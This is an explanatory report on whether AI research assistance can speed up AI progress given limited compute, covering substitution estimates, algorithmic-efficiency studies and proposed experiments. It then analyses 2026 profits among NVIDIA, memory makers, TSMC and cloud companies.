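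Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the gain per ECI point from what developers spend on running AI systems as researchers. Older research implies that improving a model by one point is equivalent to running about 15% to 30% more copies of it. If developers spend 20% of their research budgets on running these systems, research effort rises by 3% to 6% per point. For a rise of 15%, the share would have to be about 50% using the higher estimate and about 100% using the lower one. The method assumes that developers divide their budgets efficiently, and no laboratory has published the share it spends this way.

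In a note on the paper, two METR researchers who co-wrote it call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What laboratories could publish

Developers already have most of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues ask for figures that they could release without revealing how their models work.

| Figure | What it would help to measure | What is public now |
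|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Uncertain outside estimates |
| Research staff by role and seniority | Growth in human research effort | Total headcount, including other staff |
| Compute spent on experiments, by year and field | How far compute limits research | Estimates for a few companies |
| Compute spent on running AI researchers | AI's share of research effort | OpenAI's hundredfold rise, without a starting share |
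| Total research spending and an index of input prices | Growth in research effort, as a check on the other figures | Partial estimates of compute spending |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | AI's contribution beyond writing code | DeepMind's share of autonomous code changes |
| Efficiency gains at several model sizes | Whether better algorithms help without more compute | A few outside studies |
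| Change in funding after a better model | Strength of the revenue loop | Revenue, at irregular intervals |

Better surveys would also help. METR recommends asking managers how much more valuable their employees' work has become, since managers may judge it less generously than the employees do. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they could make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would give a rough idea of how well researchers and compute can replace each other.

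The most useful evidence would come from a trial in which a developer gave a new model to a random half of its research teams while the others kept the old one for a few weeks. Nobody would have to work without AI, so the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial should be less of a problem. If the new model scored five ECI points more, a gain of 9% per point would make the teams using it about 1.5 times as productive as the others, while the threshold of 15% would make them about 2.2 times as productive. A trial could distinguish those two results much more easily than it could detect the effect of a single point.

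## Whether more AI researchers can make up for scarce compute

A developer could give a new model to half its research teams and measure how much more they produced, but those teams would still need chips to test their ideas. A researcher at METR (2026) guesses that if AI made Anthropic's researchers 3.5 times as productive, research as a whole would go only about twice as fast, because the compute for experiments would stay the same.

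A formula by Ryan Greenblatt gives almost exactly that result:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the pace of AI progress takes 3.5 times as much research labour, and increasing it tenfold takes 66 times as much. The formula assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 1, so extra researchers always help. If σ were 0.5 and the weights on labour and compute stayed the same, no number of researchers could make progress more than 2.2 times as fast.

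*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses this formula to reassess METR's report, which credited AI with 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. More productive researchers have more ideas worth testing, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to buy more chips for experiments. Counting those chips separately lowers AI's share to below 50%, though the correction depends on how closely Anthropic followed that incentive. If Tadepalli is right, the revenue loop caused part of the acceleration that METR credited to the research loop, because customers and investors paid for the chips.

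### Four companies and two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from what AI companies bought. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, which gives fewer than 30 yearly observations. They had to piece together most of the figures.

| Quantity | How they measured it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | Headcounts from a commercial database | Includes staff who do no research |
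| Research compute | One third of the estimated training compute of each company's models | The ratio comes from OpenAI in 2024 alone |
| Wages | DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts, then job adverts and salary websites | Many figures are estimates |
| Price of compute | Cloud rental prices, adjusted for chip speed | They had to guess which chips each company used |

If companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for their research, then:

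ln(compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

The estimate of σ was 2.58. When the price of compute halved relative to wages, companies used about six times as much compute per employee (2^2.58 ≈ 6). With a σ of 0.5, they would have used only 1.4 times as much.

On the hardware view, however, researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest model. If the price of compute halves but the largest model needs ten times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version of their economic model, in which the inputs to research are staff and the number of full-size experiments. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is within the margin of error of zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace experiments at all.

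The two versions lead to different conclusions from the same purchases. Between 2014 and 2024, computing got much cheaper relative to wages and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as buyers do when a cheaper input can replace a more expensive one. But full-size experiments got more expensive, and a company that spends a growing share of its budget on something whose price is rising probably cannot do without it.

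Allowing for errors in the data, a rough 95% range for σ is 1.3 to 3.9 in the raw-compute version and below zero to about 0.7 in the experiments version. The upper end of the second range matches the manufacturing figure that Erdil and Barnett borrowed.

### What is wrong with the estimates

The most damaging assumption is that research compute is always a third of training compute. This implies that every company can run the same number of full-size experiments every year, so the experiments version has almost no variation to measure. It also uses training compute to help explain research compute, although one is assumed to be three times the other. The close statistical fit is therefore weak evidence for that version. Whitfill and Wu warn that its estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed.

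The amounts also look wrong. A commenter on an earlier version calculated that the method puts OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, when the company spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. Whitfill and Wu replied that an error of the same proportion every year would not affect σ. However, σ would be affected if the error grew along with the industry.

Another commenter doubted that companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and chips. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18, yet Anthropic spends more on chips than on researchers. It may buy chips to serve customers, or to have them ready once AI can do the research. It may also be unable to train and manage new staff faster. In any of these cases, spending is a poor guide to how well researchers can replace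 experiments.

Whitfill and Wu leaned slightly towards the experiments version when they first published the results. If the raw-compute version were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed σ, but doing so changed σ completely. That argument fails if both versions are wrong. Both versions also count all employees equally, so neither can show what smarter or faster researchers would do with the same chips.

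### When better algorithms make experiments cheaper

Davidson's earlier point that more efficient algorithms also let developers run more experiments matters more for the research loop than any flaw in the data. If each doubling of efficiency doubles both the AI researchers and the experiments that a developer can run, experiments don't become scarcer relative to researchers, so σ doesn't matter. Progress then accelerates under the same condition given earlier for a σ above 1. When a commenter raised this point, one of the paper's authors replied that it had changed their view.

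The argument holds only if the compute needed for experiments falls as fast as the compute needed to run AI researchers. Experiments are mostly training runs, while AI researchers run on inference, and efficiency may improve faster in one than in the other. When σ is below 1, the slower of the two limits progress.

Erdil's point about scale is another objection, because tests at the size of the developer's best model won't take less compute if that model keeps getting more capable. The developer could avoid this by holding its best model's capability fixed for a while and using less and less compute to train a model to that level.

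### Gains that grow with the size of the model

A shortage of chips could also reduce the value of the algorithms that researchers find. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and replaced its modern parts with older ones. Most of the modern parts less than doubled efficiency. Together, the tested changes since the LSTM, the transformer's predecessor, improved it by a factor of 7.9. Including published estimates for changes they did not test raised the total to about 76.

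They then trained both designs at several sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they set a harder target. Extending that trend to the training runs of 2023 gives 352-fold. A better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data adds a factor of 3.7 at that scale, and everything else adds 2.6. The product is roughly 3,400, much closer to the original estimate. The transformer and the balancing rule account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

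On this account, two discoveries became more valuable every year because developers kept buying compute. Measured efficiency can therefore rise for years after a discovery even if nobody finds anything new, but this part of the gain would stop growing if the stock of chips did. Researchers would also find it harder to recognise the next advance like the transformer, since its advantage might not appear in a small experiment. At 10^16 operations, a tiny training run, algorithms improved perhaps 20-fold over the whole period, less than the 32-fold that Moore's Law would give in ten years.

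The factor of 352 is an extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and better tuning might have narrowed the LSTM's disadvantage. Gundlach and colleagues did not test changes in data, and their study covers only the period before developers began training models to reason at length. The 22,000-fold estimate is also uncertain. Epoch AI writes that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten.

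Discovering an algorithm can take much less compute than using it. Peter Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. Among those that needed a significant amount, the compute required doubled every year. He considered limits as strict as eight NVIDIA H100 chips, but still concluded that limits on compute alone probably would not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, his list counts minor and major innovations equally. If a few innovations produce most of the gain, a limit that blocked only those few could remove most of a developer's progress.

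Algorithmic progress may also depend less on scale than its history suggests. Developers expected to have far more compute within a few years, so they had good reason to pursue designs that would work well at that scale and to drop ideas that helped only smaller models. With a fixed stock of chips, the same researchers would look for ways to save compute at the current scale. There is no direct evidence of how much they would find, because leading developers' compute grew throughout the period.

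In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that the problem is small if companies measure progress over short periods. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 1 unit of compute in 2025 and a better one with 3 units in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10 units to match the newer model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But part of that gain comes from the larger training run. If the company uses the 2026 algorithms to train a model with only 1 unit, the 2025 algorithms need 2.5 units to match it, so the gain is 2.5-fold.

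Davidson considers a correction of this kind too small to seriously slow an explosion, but it still matters near the threshold. On a logarithmic scale, his example cuts the growth of efficiency by about a quarter. The same cut would lower the highest loop strength calculated earlier from 1.18 to about 0.9, so growth would slow instead of accelerating.

### Where the research budget goes

Anthropic's own account seems to support both sides. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, published a chart in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* of how well its models predicted text after pre-training. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far fewer, and he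 thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in a single run. Yet he also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning all need so much of it.

These statements are compatible because final training runs use so little of the total, as Denain and Wu's estimates showed. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for OLMo 3, a family of models whose developers publish their training methods in unusual detail. If final runs use 10% of the total, as at OpenAI in 2024, a developer that halves the compute for its next model frees only 5% of its research chips.

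Gains after pre-training are also easy to miss. Three versions of Claude Sonnet released between June 2024 and February 2025 predicted text equally well after pre-training, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 130 to 140.5. Much of that improvement probably came from reinforcement learning, which also uses compute.

Kaplan's account does not show what Anthropic could have done with a fixed number of chips, because Anthropic's spending on compute was rising steeply at the time. The company also has a policy reason to stress how little the size of a training run reveals. American AI laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations, and Anthropic has argued since June that it should be 10^25.

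The split between spending on staff and chips depends on what counts as research compute. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose article gave compute two-thirds of the weight in research, start with the $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute in OpenAI's 2024 budget, which puts compute's share at 59%. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a broader range of research costs, raises it to about 75%. If all of the $5 billion that Epoch AI estimates for research and training counted as research compute, the share would be 88%.

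OpenAI's spending on compute also grew faster than its staff between 2022 and 2025, at about 3.7-fold a year compared with 2.3-fold. If compute has a weight of two-thirds in the opening calculation, instead of Greenblatt's 0.45, a 3.5-fold gain in labour speeds up research by a factor of only 1.5.

### What happens to researchers' pay

Salaries are the smaller part of the budget, but the most sought-after researchers earn a scarcity rent because few people have helped to train a leading model, and others can learn how only by working at one of a handful of companies. Google discussed paying about $43 million per employee for Mechanize, which gives an idea of what such experience can be worth.

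Scarce compute makes researchers who choose experiments well more valuable. If a researcher's judgement made $5 billion of annual compute go 1% further, she would save her employer $50 million a year. When the supply of chips is fixed, choosing the right experiments is one of the few ways left to speed up progress, so developers may bid more for the people who do it best.

An AI system that could make the same choices would remove this rent, because no employer would pay a person much more than it costs to run the AI. In the earlier example, where AI multiplied research labour tenfold while the stock of chips stayed fixed, pay per researcher would fall by 97% at σ = 0.5, by 68% at σ = 1 and by 34% at σ = 2. These figures assume that the AI is a perfect replacement for every researcher and that research keeps its value.

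Before that point, some researchers may earn more. If AI writes the code and runs the experiments but cannot choose a direction, the people who can choose one become the scarce input, like Marshall's plasterers. Anthropic's test of research decisions suggests this was still the case in spring 2026, since Mythos Preview rarely improved on researchers who had already chosen well. Programmers who mainly carry out other people's ideas would lose bargaining power sooner.

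A developer would not gain much from lower salaries alone. OpenAI's entire 2024 payroll would have paid for only about 14% more research compute, based on Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute. If every developer spent the savings on scarce chips, part of the economic rent that researchers had earned would go to chip suppliers.

### Work that has to happen in order

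Adding researchers or chips cannot remove every delay, because some steps must wait for others. An example shows how low Trammell's ceiling on parallel work could be.

Suppose an improvement takes six rounds of experiments, each based on the results of the last. Each experiment runs for two weeks, and people then need four weeks to interpret it and design the next one, so the project takes 36 weeks. AI researchers who think instantly would finish in 12 weeks, three times as fast. Adding more of them would not shorten the project further, because the six experiments would still have to run one after another.

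A developer could use extra chips to shorten the wait by starting every possible follow-up at once, before any results are in. If each experiment has three possible outcomes, all six rounds could run in the first two weeks, but they would take 364 experiments instead of six. Faster chips and better connections between them would help more, because they shorten each run. If time becomes the main limit, suppliers of the fastest hardware should therefore gain more than suppliers of cheap bulk computing.

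### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think further study of the existing data would add little, and that the most useful next step is to run experiments. They suggest randomly assigning research teams different amounts of compute and comparing what each team discovers.

Cutting compute alone would not distinguish well between possible values of σ, so a developer should also give some of the teams more researchers, human or AI. The table shows each kind of team's research effort, assuming that labour and compute start with equal weight and a normal team scores 100.

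| Team | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal staff, a tenth of the compute | 18 | 32 | 43 |
| Ten times the staff, a tenth of the compute | 20 | 100 | 302 |

If the large teams with few chips made hardly more discoveries than the small ones, compute would be a hard limit and a software explosion would be unlikely. If they made more discoveries than the normal teams, researchers could more than make up for the missing chips. The number of discoveries would vary less than the table suggests, because people on a larger team duplicate more of each other's work. Important discoveries are also rare, so the trial would need many teams or a long time. Teams would have to keep their results to themselves until the end, which a company racing its competitors might not accept.

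Ho and Whitfill also want to know how often an improvement found in a small training run still works in a large one. If it usually does, a developer can replace one large experiment with many small ones, and AI researchers can do plenty of useful work on existing chips. If large runs often reverse the ranking of ideas tested in small runs, the developer needs more hardware to tell good ideas from bad. Only a few companies have enough chips to run this test at full scale.

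They also proposed separating the effect of better data from that of better algorithms, which the experiment on Patel's website has since done with tiny models. If data explains most of the progress, they would consider a software explosion less likely.

Davidson's comparison would need the fewest resources, since a company would only have to train this year's algorithms with last year's compute and publish the result. Outsiders may soon be able to check such figures. Anthropic began reporting how it divides its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It also plans to give independent evaluators about as much access to its systems and data as its own risk assessors have.

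## Who earned what in 2026 from chips, memory, clouds and power

Model developers spend more on compute than on staff, so much of the money they raise and earn soon becomes their suppliers' revenue. Until 2025, NVIDIA made by far the largest profit from this spending. In the autumn of 2026, the Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix together earned almost twice as much as NVIDIA.

### The latest quarter

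The results below cover August to October 2026 for NVIDIA and July to September for the others. Amounts in won are converted at about 1,330 to the dollar.

| Layer | Company | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI processors and networking | NVIDIA | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% |
| Memory, with some other chips | Samsung's chip division | $110 billion | $80 billion | 72% |
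| Memory | SK Hynix | $79 billion | $63 billion | 80% |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC | $46.7 billion | $27.4 billion | 59% |

The first row comes from NVIDIA's own release. The others come from Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026), Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026) and 박's *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (2026). The profits can be added together without double counting, but the revenues can't, because NVIDIA's sales include what it pays for memory and manufacturing.

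Samsung's chip division alone earned slightly more than NVIDIA, and the two Korean companies together earned about $143 billion. The comparison slightly favours NVIDIA, because its quarter ended almost a month later and its revenue was growing by 20% a quarter. Samsung's division also makes processors and manufactures chips for other firms, but Xinhua attributes its record to memory for AI.

SK Hynix lost 11.6 trillion won on currency movements and wrote down its investments by 22.9 trillion, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. These losses and tax reduced its operating profit of 83.3 trillion won to a net profit of 39.8 trillion. Neither loss came from selling memory, so operating profit is a better guide than net profit to what each layer earned from AI.

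### How profit shifted towards memory

NVIDIA reported in a filing that its operating profit was $19.9 billion in May to July 2024, about five times SK Hynix's operating profit in roughly the same months. NVIDIA still earned more than four times as much a year later, but only 1.2 times as much by autumn 2026.

| Operating margin | Mid-2024 | Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 66% | 63% | 67% |
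| SK Hynix | 33% | 47% | 80% |
| TSMC | 43% | 51% | 59% |

NVIDIA's 2024 figure leaves out the cost of shares it gave to staff, which makes it look a little better relative to the later ones.

NVIDIA's profit more than doubled between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026 and its margin rose, so memory makers' gains did not come at its expense. Total spending on AI hardware grew, and memory makers took most of the increase. In autumn 2025, SK Hynix and all of Samsung, including its phone and television businesses, made a combined profit of about 23.5 trillion won, roughly half of NVIDIA's. The timing fits the view that profit goes to whoever sells the scarcest input, since memory had become one of the tightest constraints by 2026.

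However, NVIDIA's shares fell more than 36% in the month before it announced these results, according to *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026). Its co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive during that month, so the fall is weak evidence that investors expect lower profits from chips in general.

### Why memory became so profitable

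SK Hynix raised its profit mainly by charging more rather than selling more, which is how scarcity rent appears in company accounts. In the third quarter it shipped about 10% more DRAM than in the second, while the average price rose by well over 20%. Its operating margin had already reached 76% in the second quarter, as 박 and 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "10여개 고객과 5년 LTA"⋯AI 메모리 공급부족 장기화 전망[컨콜종합]*, reported.

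New factories take a long time to build. SK Hynix is filling one new plant, M15X, by the end of 2026 and preparing the first of several at Yongin. Its managers told analysts that investing more and building more factories does not automatically increase supply. High-performance memory takes more manufacturing steps than ordinary memory, and fitting more data on a wafer gets harder with each generation.

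Ordinary DRAM seems to have been more profitable than HBM in 2026. It became scarce as memory makers gave factory space to HBM for AI, and its price can rise within months, whereas HBM makers and their largest customers settle prices well in advance. SK Hynix expects the profitability gap to narrow considerably in 2027 because it has agreed higher HBM prices for that year.

Only three large companies sell advanced memory, and all of them are short of capacity. SK Hynix says customers want more than twice as much as it can supply. None of the three gains by cutting prices to win orders from the others, because it has no spare capacity to fill those orders.

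Buyers are starting to economise on memory. Some large customers, including NVIDIA according to press reports, plan to use stacks of eight memory chips instead of twelve. SK Hynix replied that customers are spreading a limited supply over more processors, and that larger chips in the next generation will make up for much of the lost capacity. It also expects to sell more stacks, each of which needs its own base chip and packaging. If smaller stacks work nearly as well, however, memory makers will find it harder to keep raising prices, because customers will have a partial substitute.

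### What buyers of phones and PCs pay

Some of the memory makers' profit comes from people who never use AI, because phones and PCs also need DRAM. SK Hynix expects phone and PC shipments to fall because of high prices and shortages. NVIDIA blamed memory prices for slower sales of its chips for home computers.

Samsung both sells memory and buys it for its own devices. Its chip division earned 106.5 trillion won of the company's 107.4 trillion in operating profit, leaving 0.9 trillion from its other businesses, including phones and televisions. Expensive memory is probably one reason those businesses earned so little.

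Neither Korean memory maker publishes its profit by type of customer, but their data-centre profit can be roughly compared with NVIDIA's. NVIDIA got 93% of its revenue from data centres, so perhaps $72 billion of its operating profit came from them. The two memory makers earned more than that from data centres if data centres brought in over half of their combined profit. Both name AI servers as the main reason for their growth, so this is likely but not certain.

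The distinction matters for the revenue loop. AI caused much of the rise in phone memory prices, so the extra profit is in one sense a gain from AI. But it comes from phone buyers and would not depend on whether AI customers ever pay enough to justify the data centres.

### Five-year contracts and price bands

Memory makers have earned large profits before and lost them when new factories opened. This time they are trying to keep some of the gain through long-term contracts. According to 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*, SK Hynix has signed such contracts with 14 major customers, including large cloud companies. The contracts normally last five years and cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The price follows the market within a range agreed in advance, and the customer pays a deposit.

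Suppose memory costs $100 today and a contract keeps the customer's price between $70 and $130. If the market price rises to $200, the customer pays $130 and saves $70. If it falls to $40, the customer still pays $70, which is $30 more than the market price. The memory maker gives up part of the profit from a worse shortage in exchange for some protection against a glut.

The three producers' terms differ:

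| Company | Share of capacity | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Over 50% for 2027 and 2028 | Price range and deposit, varying by customer |
| Samsung | 60–70% planned | Five years, extended by a year each year; advance payments; minimum price for standard memory |
| Micron | Not stated | Mostly to the end of 2030; price bands; payment due even if the customer does not take the memory |

Most of this comparison comes from *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* (박, 2026). The contracts fix quantities more firmly than prices, which the parties renegotiate every six or twelve months. Accounts conflict on whether SK Hynix's contracts cap prices. *报道：SK海力士与客户签订无价格上限的长期供应合约* (张) cited a report by the trade paper DIGITIMES that SK Hynix was the only memory maker whose contracts had no price ceiling. But in October the company described prices as moving within an agreed range, which suggests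 that at least some of its contracts have a ceiling.

Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said that the gross margin at the minimum price in the company's long-term supply contracts would be far above any earlier peak in the industry (박, 2026, *마이크론 회장이 밝힌 '메모리 장기공급계약'의 비밀*). He described the industry's older "long-term" agreements as little more than 12-month handshakes that nobody could enforce.

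A floor like that can make a temporary rent more valuable. In the earlier example, a production line that earned $25 of scarcity rent a year was worth about $62 if the shortage ended after three years. A contract that preserved $10 of that rent a year for two more years would raise the line's value to about $75.

That assumes customers pay. Fourteen of Micron's contracts commit customers to at least $100 billion in total, and the company has secured $18 billion in cash deposits across 16 contracts. A customer that left during a glut would lose its deposit, and Micron would have to pursue the customer for the rest of its commitment. Micron might prefer to renegotiate with a large cloud company that it hopes to supply for another decade.

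SK Hynix argues that oversupply is unlikely because it expands only to meet confirmed demand. But a cloud company can sign with all three producers, and all three may build factories based on the same forecast of AI use. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter*, is rightly cautious in writing that the industry's boom-and-bust pattern is giving way "for now". Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*, notes that customers sign partly to control their costs, so they evidently fear further price rises.

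Little of the rent is going straight back into the research or revenue loops. SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to its shareholders for 2026, though it will also spend considerably more on factories in 2027. NVIDIA paid its shareholders $28.1 billion in a single quarter.

### Why TSMC has raised its prices less

TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI processors, so by the usual rules it should be able to charge at least as much as three competing memory makers. It has raised its margin by far less. A simple calculation shows how large the difference is. If a company's costs per unit stay the same, then:

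price now / price before = (1 − old margin) / (1 − new margin)

SK Hynix's margin rose from 47% to 80% in a year, which would have taken a 2.6-fold price increase if costs had stayed the same. TSMC's rose from 50.6% to 58.7%, which would have taken an increase of about 20%. The earlier TSMC figure comes from heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*. These are not estimates of actual prices, because costs did change, and fuller factories and newer products also affect margins. But the gap between the two companies is too wide for those factors to explain.

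One reason is that one maker's standard DRAM can replace another's, so its price moves with the market. A processor designed for TSMC's factories, by contrast, cannot move to Samsung's without months or years of redesign. This gives TSMC power over customers who have finished a design, but they choose a factory before starting each one. If TSMC raised prices as much as a shortage allowed, customers would have a strong reason to help Samsung or Intel become a real alternative for the next generation of chips.

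New manufacturing processes also lower TSMC's margin for a while. *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that the company's gross margin fell from the previous quarter because it shipped more 2-nanometre chips. A new process usually starts with expensive equipment and a higher share of faulty chips. The 2-nanometre process brought in only 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue, so it will probably affect margins for some time. *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that TSMC expects fourth-quarter revenue of $52.3–54.3 billion.

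However, TSMC had told investors to expect an operating margin of 56% to 58% for the third quarter (TSMC, 2026) and did slightly better, so it was not holding its margin down to a fixed level.

With the same costs and volume, TSMC would need about $50 billion more revenue a quarter to reach SK Hynix's margin. NVIDIA, Apple and TSMC's other customers would have to absorb that sum or pass it on. Some of the profit that seems to come from NVIDIA's pricing power therefore exists because TSMC, its main manufacturer, has chosen not to charge more.

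ASML also has no rival for its most advanced machines, yet its gross margin was about 52% in the third quarter of 2025, well below NVIDIA's. A sole supplier can charge high prices, but it may choose not to if it depends on a few customers for decades.

### Why NVIDIA expects a lower margin

NVIDIA's gross margin was 74.8% in August to October. The company expects 71% to 72% for the next quarter, according to its outlook as reproduced in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). Colette Kress, then its finance chief, had already explained why in August in NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), saying that memory prices had risen more than the company expected and were "headed even higher into next year". Moriarty's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'* (2026) reports that Huang told Fox Business the company had decided to "rip the band-aid off"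 and lower expectations at once.

NVIDIA has raised its own prices, but the increases only take effect in its next financial year, which starts in February 2027. This is probably because customers had already placed orders at agreed prices. NVIDIA expects a gross margin of 72% to 73% for that financial year.

NVIDIA's forecast is consistent with the company passing on the higher cost of memory without profiting from it, although changes in its product mix could produce the same result. For every $100 of sales, its direct costs were $25.20 in the latest quarter and are forecast to be about $28.50 in the next. If NVIDIA adds the extra $3.30 to its price, it keeps the same $74.80 of gross profit on a sale of $103.30, and its margin is 72.4%, which is within the range it forecast. To get back to a 74.8% margin, it would have to raise the price by about 13%, charging customers for the memory plus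 its usual markup.

If NVIDIA meets the midpoint of its forecasts, its total gross profit will still rise, from $87 billion to about $93 billion on revenue of $130 billion, though the quarter is a week longer than usual. Memory makers are taking part of the growth in NVIDIA's revenue, but they have not reduced its profit.

NVIDIA's purchase commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mainly to secure memory, according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. Most of that falls due by January 2029. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put supplier commitments at $390 billion in November, out of $540 billion in commitments to suppliers and customers. These orders help NVIDIA outbid competitors for scarce parts, but they would become a burden if demand for its processors fell before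 the memory arrived.

### What cloud companies keep

The companies that buy NVIDIA's chips and rent them out have to earn back what they pay for them. On its August call, NVIDIA told analysts that its largest cloud customers' revenue was growing faster and their margins were widening. NVIDIA has an interest in describing its customers as healthy, but the big cloud companies' own reports for July to September 2025 show that they started from a comfortable position.

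| Business | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | $33.0 billion | $11.4 billion | 35% |
| Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud division | $30.9 billion | $13.4 billion | 43% |
| Google Cloud | $15.2 billion | $3.6 billion | 24% |
| CoreWeave | $1.4 billion | $0.05 billion | 4% |

The first three also sell storage, databases and software, which have little to do with AI, and Microsoft's division includes more than its Azure cloud. CoreWeave mainly rents out NVIDIA chips, so its results are a better measure of profit from AI computing. It earned almost nothing after running costs and made a loss after interest on its debts. The Information reported in 2025 that Oracle's gross profit from renting out servers with NVIDIA chips was only 14 cents per dollar of revenue in one summer quarter. New data centres cost money before they are full, and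 Oracle said it expected margins of 30% to 40% on AI infrastructure over time.

In 2025, at least, most of the profit on a rented AI chip went to the chip's suppliers. Rental prices have since risen, which benefits cloud companies that bought their chips earlier and rent them out by the hour, but not those that signed long contracts at a fixed price.

Cloud margins also depend on how long a company estimates it will use its chips. It spreads the cost of a chip over those years, which accountants call depreciation, instead of recording it all in the year of purchase. NVIDIA says it can earn about $40 billion per gigawatt of data-centre capacity from its newest system, Vera Rubin. Suppose a cloud company pays that amount for one gigawatt, rents out the capacity for $13 billion a year and spends $3 billion a year on power, buildings and staff.

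| Expected life of the equipment | Depreciation a year | Operating profit a year | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $10 billion | $0 | 0% |
| 5 years | $8 billion | $2 billion | 15% |
| 6 years | $6.7 billion | $3.3 billion | 26% |

In every row, the company spends and receives the same cash during the equipment's first four years. Whether it has made money depends on what customers will pay to use the equipment in the fifth and sixth years. Large cloud companies mostly assume that equipment lasts five to six years. High rents for NVIDIA's H100, released in 2022, support that assumption so far, but a shortage is keeping old chips valuable. If new chips became plentiful, rents for old ones could fall well before companies had finished writing them off.

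NVIDIA has also begun to take a share of some smaller cloud companies' rental revenue above a certain level. In return, it promises to pay for part of their capacity if nobody else does, which helps them borrow. "We get paid twice", Kress told analysts, once for the hardware and again from the rent. But a fall in rents would cost NVIDIA money as a guarantor just when its chip sales were likely to weaken. In July 2026 its future commitments under these agreements came to $36 billion.

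### In-house chips as a way to keep NVIDIA's margin

At NVIDIA's gross margin of 75%, equipment that it sells for $10 billion costs about $2.5 billion to make. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design their own AI chips largely to avoid paying the difference. They save only part of it, because they have to pay for design engineers and software, and they usually also pay a partner such as Broadcom or MediaTek to help turn the design into a finished chip.

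Suppose in-house chips that do the same work cost 65% as much as NVIDIA's, plus $1 billion a year for design and software. A cloud company that would otherwise spend $10 billion a year on NVIDIA equipment pays $7.5 billion and saves a quarter. One that would otherwise spend $2 billion pays $2.3 billion, or $300 million more. This is why the largest buyers have their own chips and most other companies do not.

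Cloud companies' in-house chips have not yet reduced their purchases from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's revenue from the largest cloud companies doubled in the year to July 2026, though its revenue from other data-centre customers grew faster, by 138%. Amazon has its own Trainium chips but agreed in August to install another 2 million NVIDIA processors by mid-2028. NVIDIA blames the fall in its margin on memory, not on competition from its customers. Having its own chips may still help a cloud company negotiate a better price, which would not show up as lower sales.

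A shortage of power can make NVIDIA's chips worth their higher price. In the example above, a one-gigawatt site earned $13 billion a year. If in-house equipment for the site cost $12 billion less than NVIDIA's but did 20% less work with the same electricity, the cloud company would lose $2.6 billion of revenue a year. Over five years it would lose $13 billion, which is more than it saved. If power were plentiful, it could make up the lost work by building a larger site.

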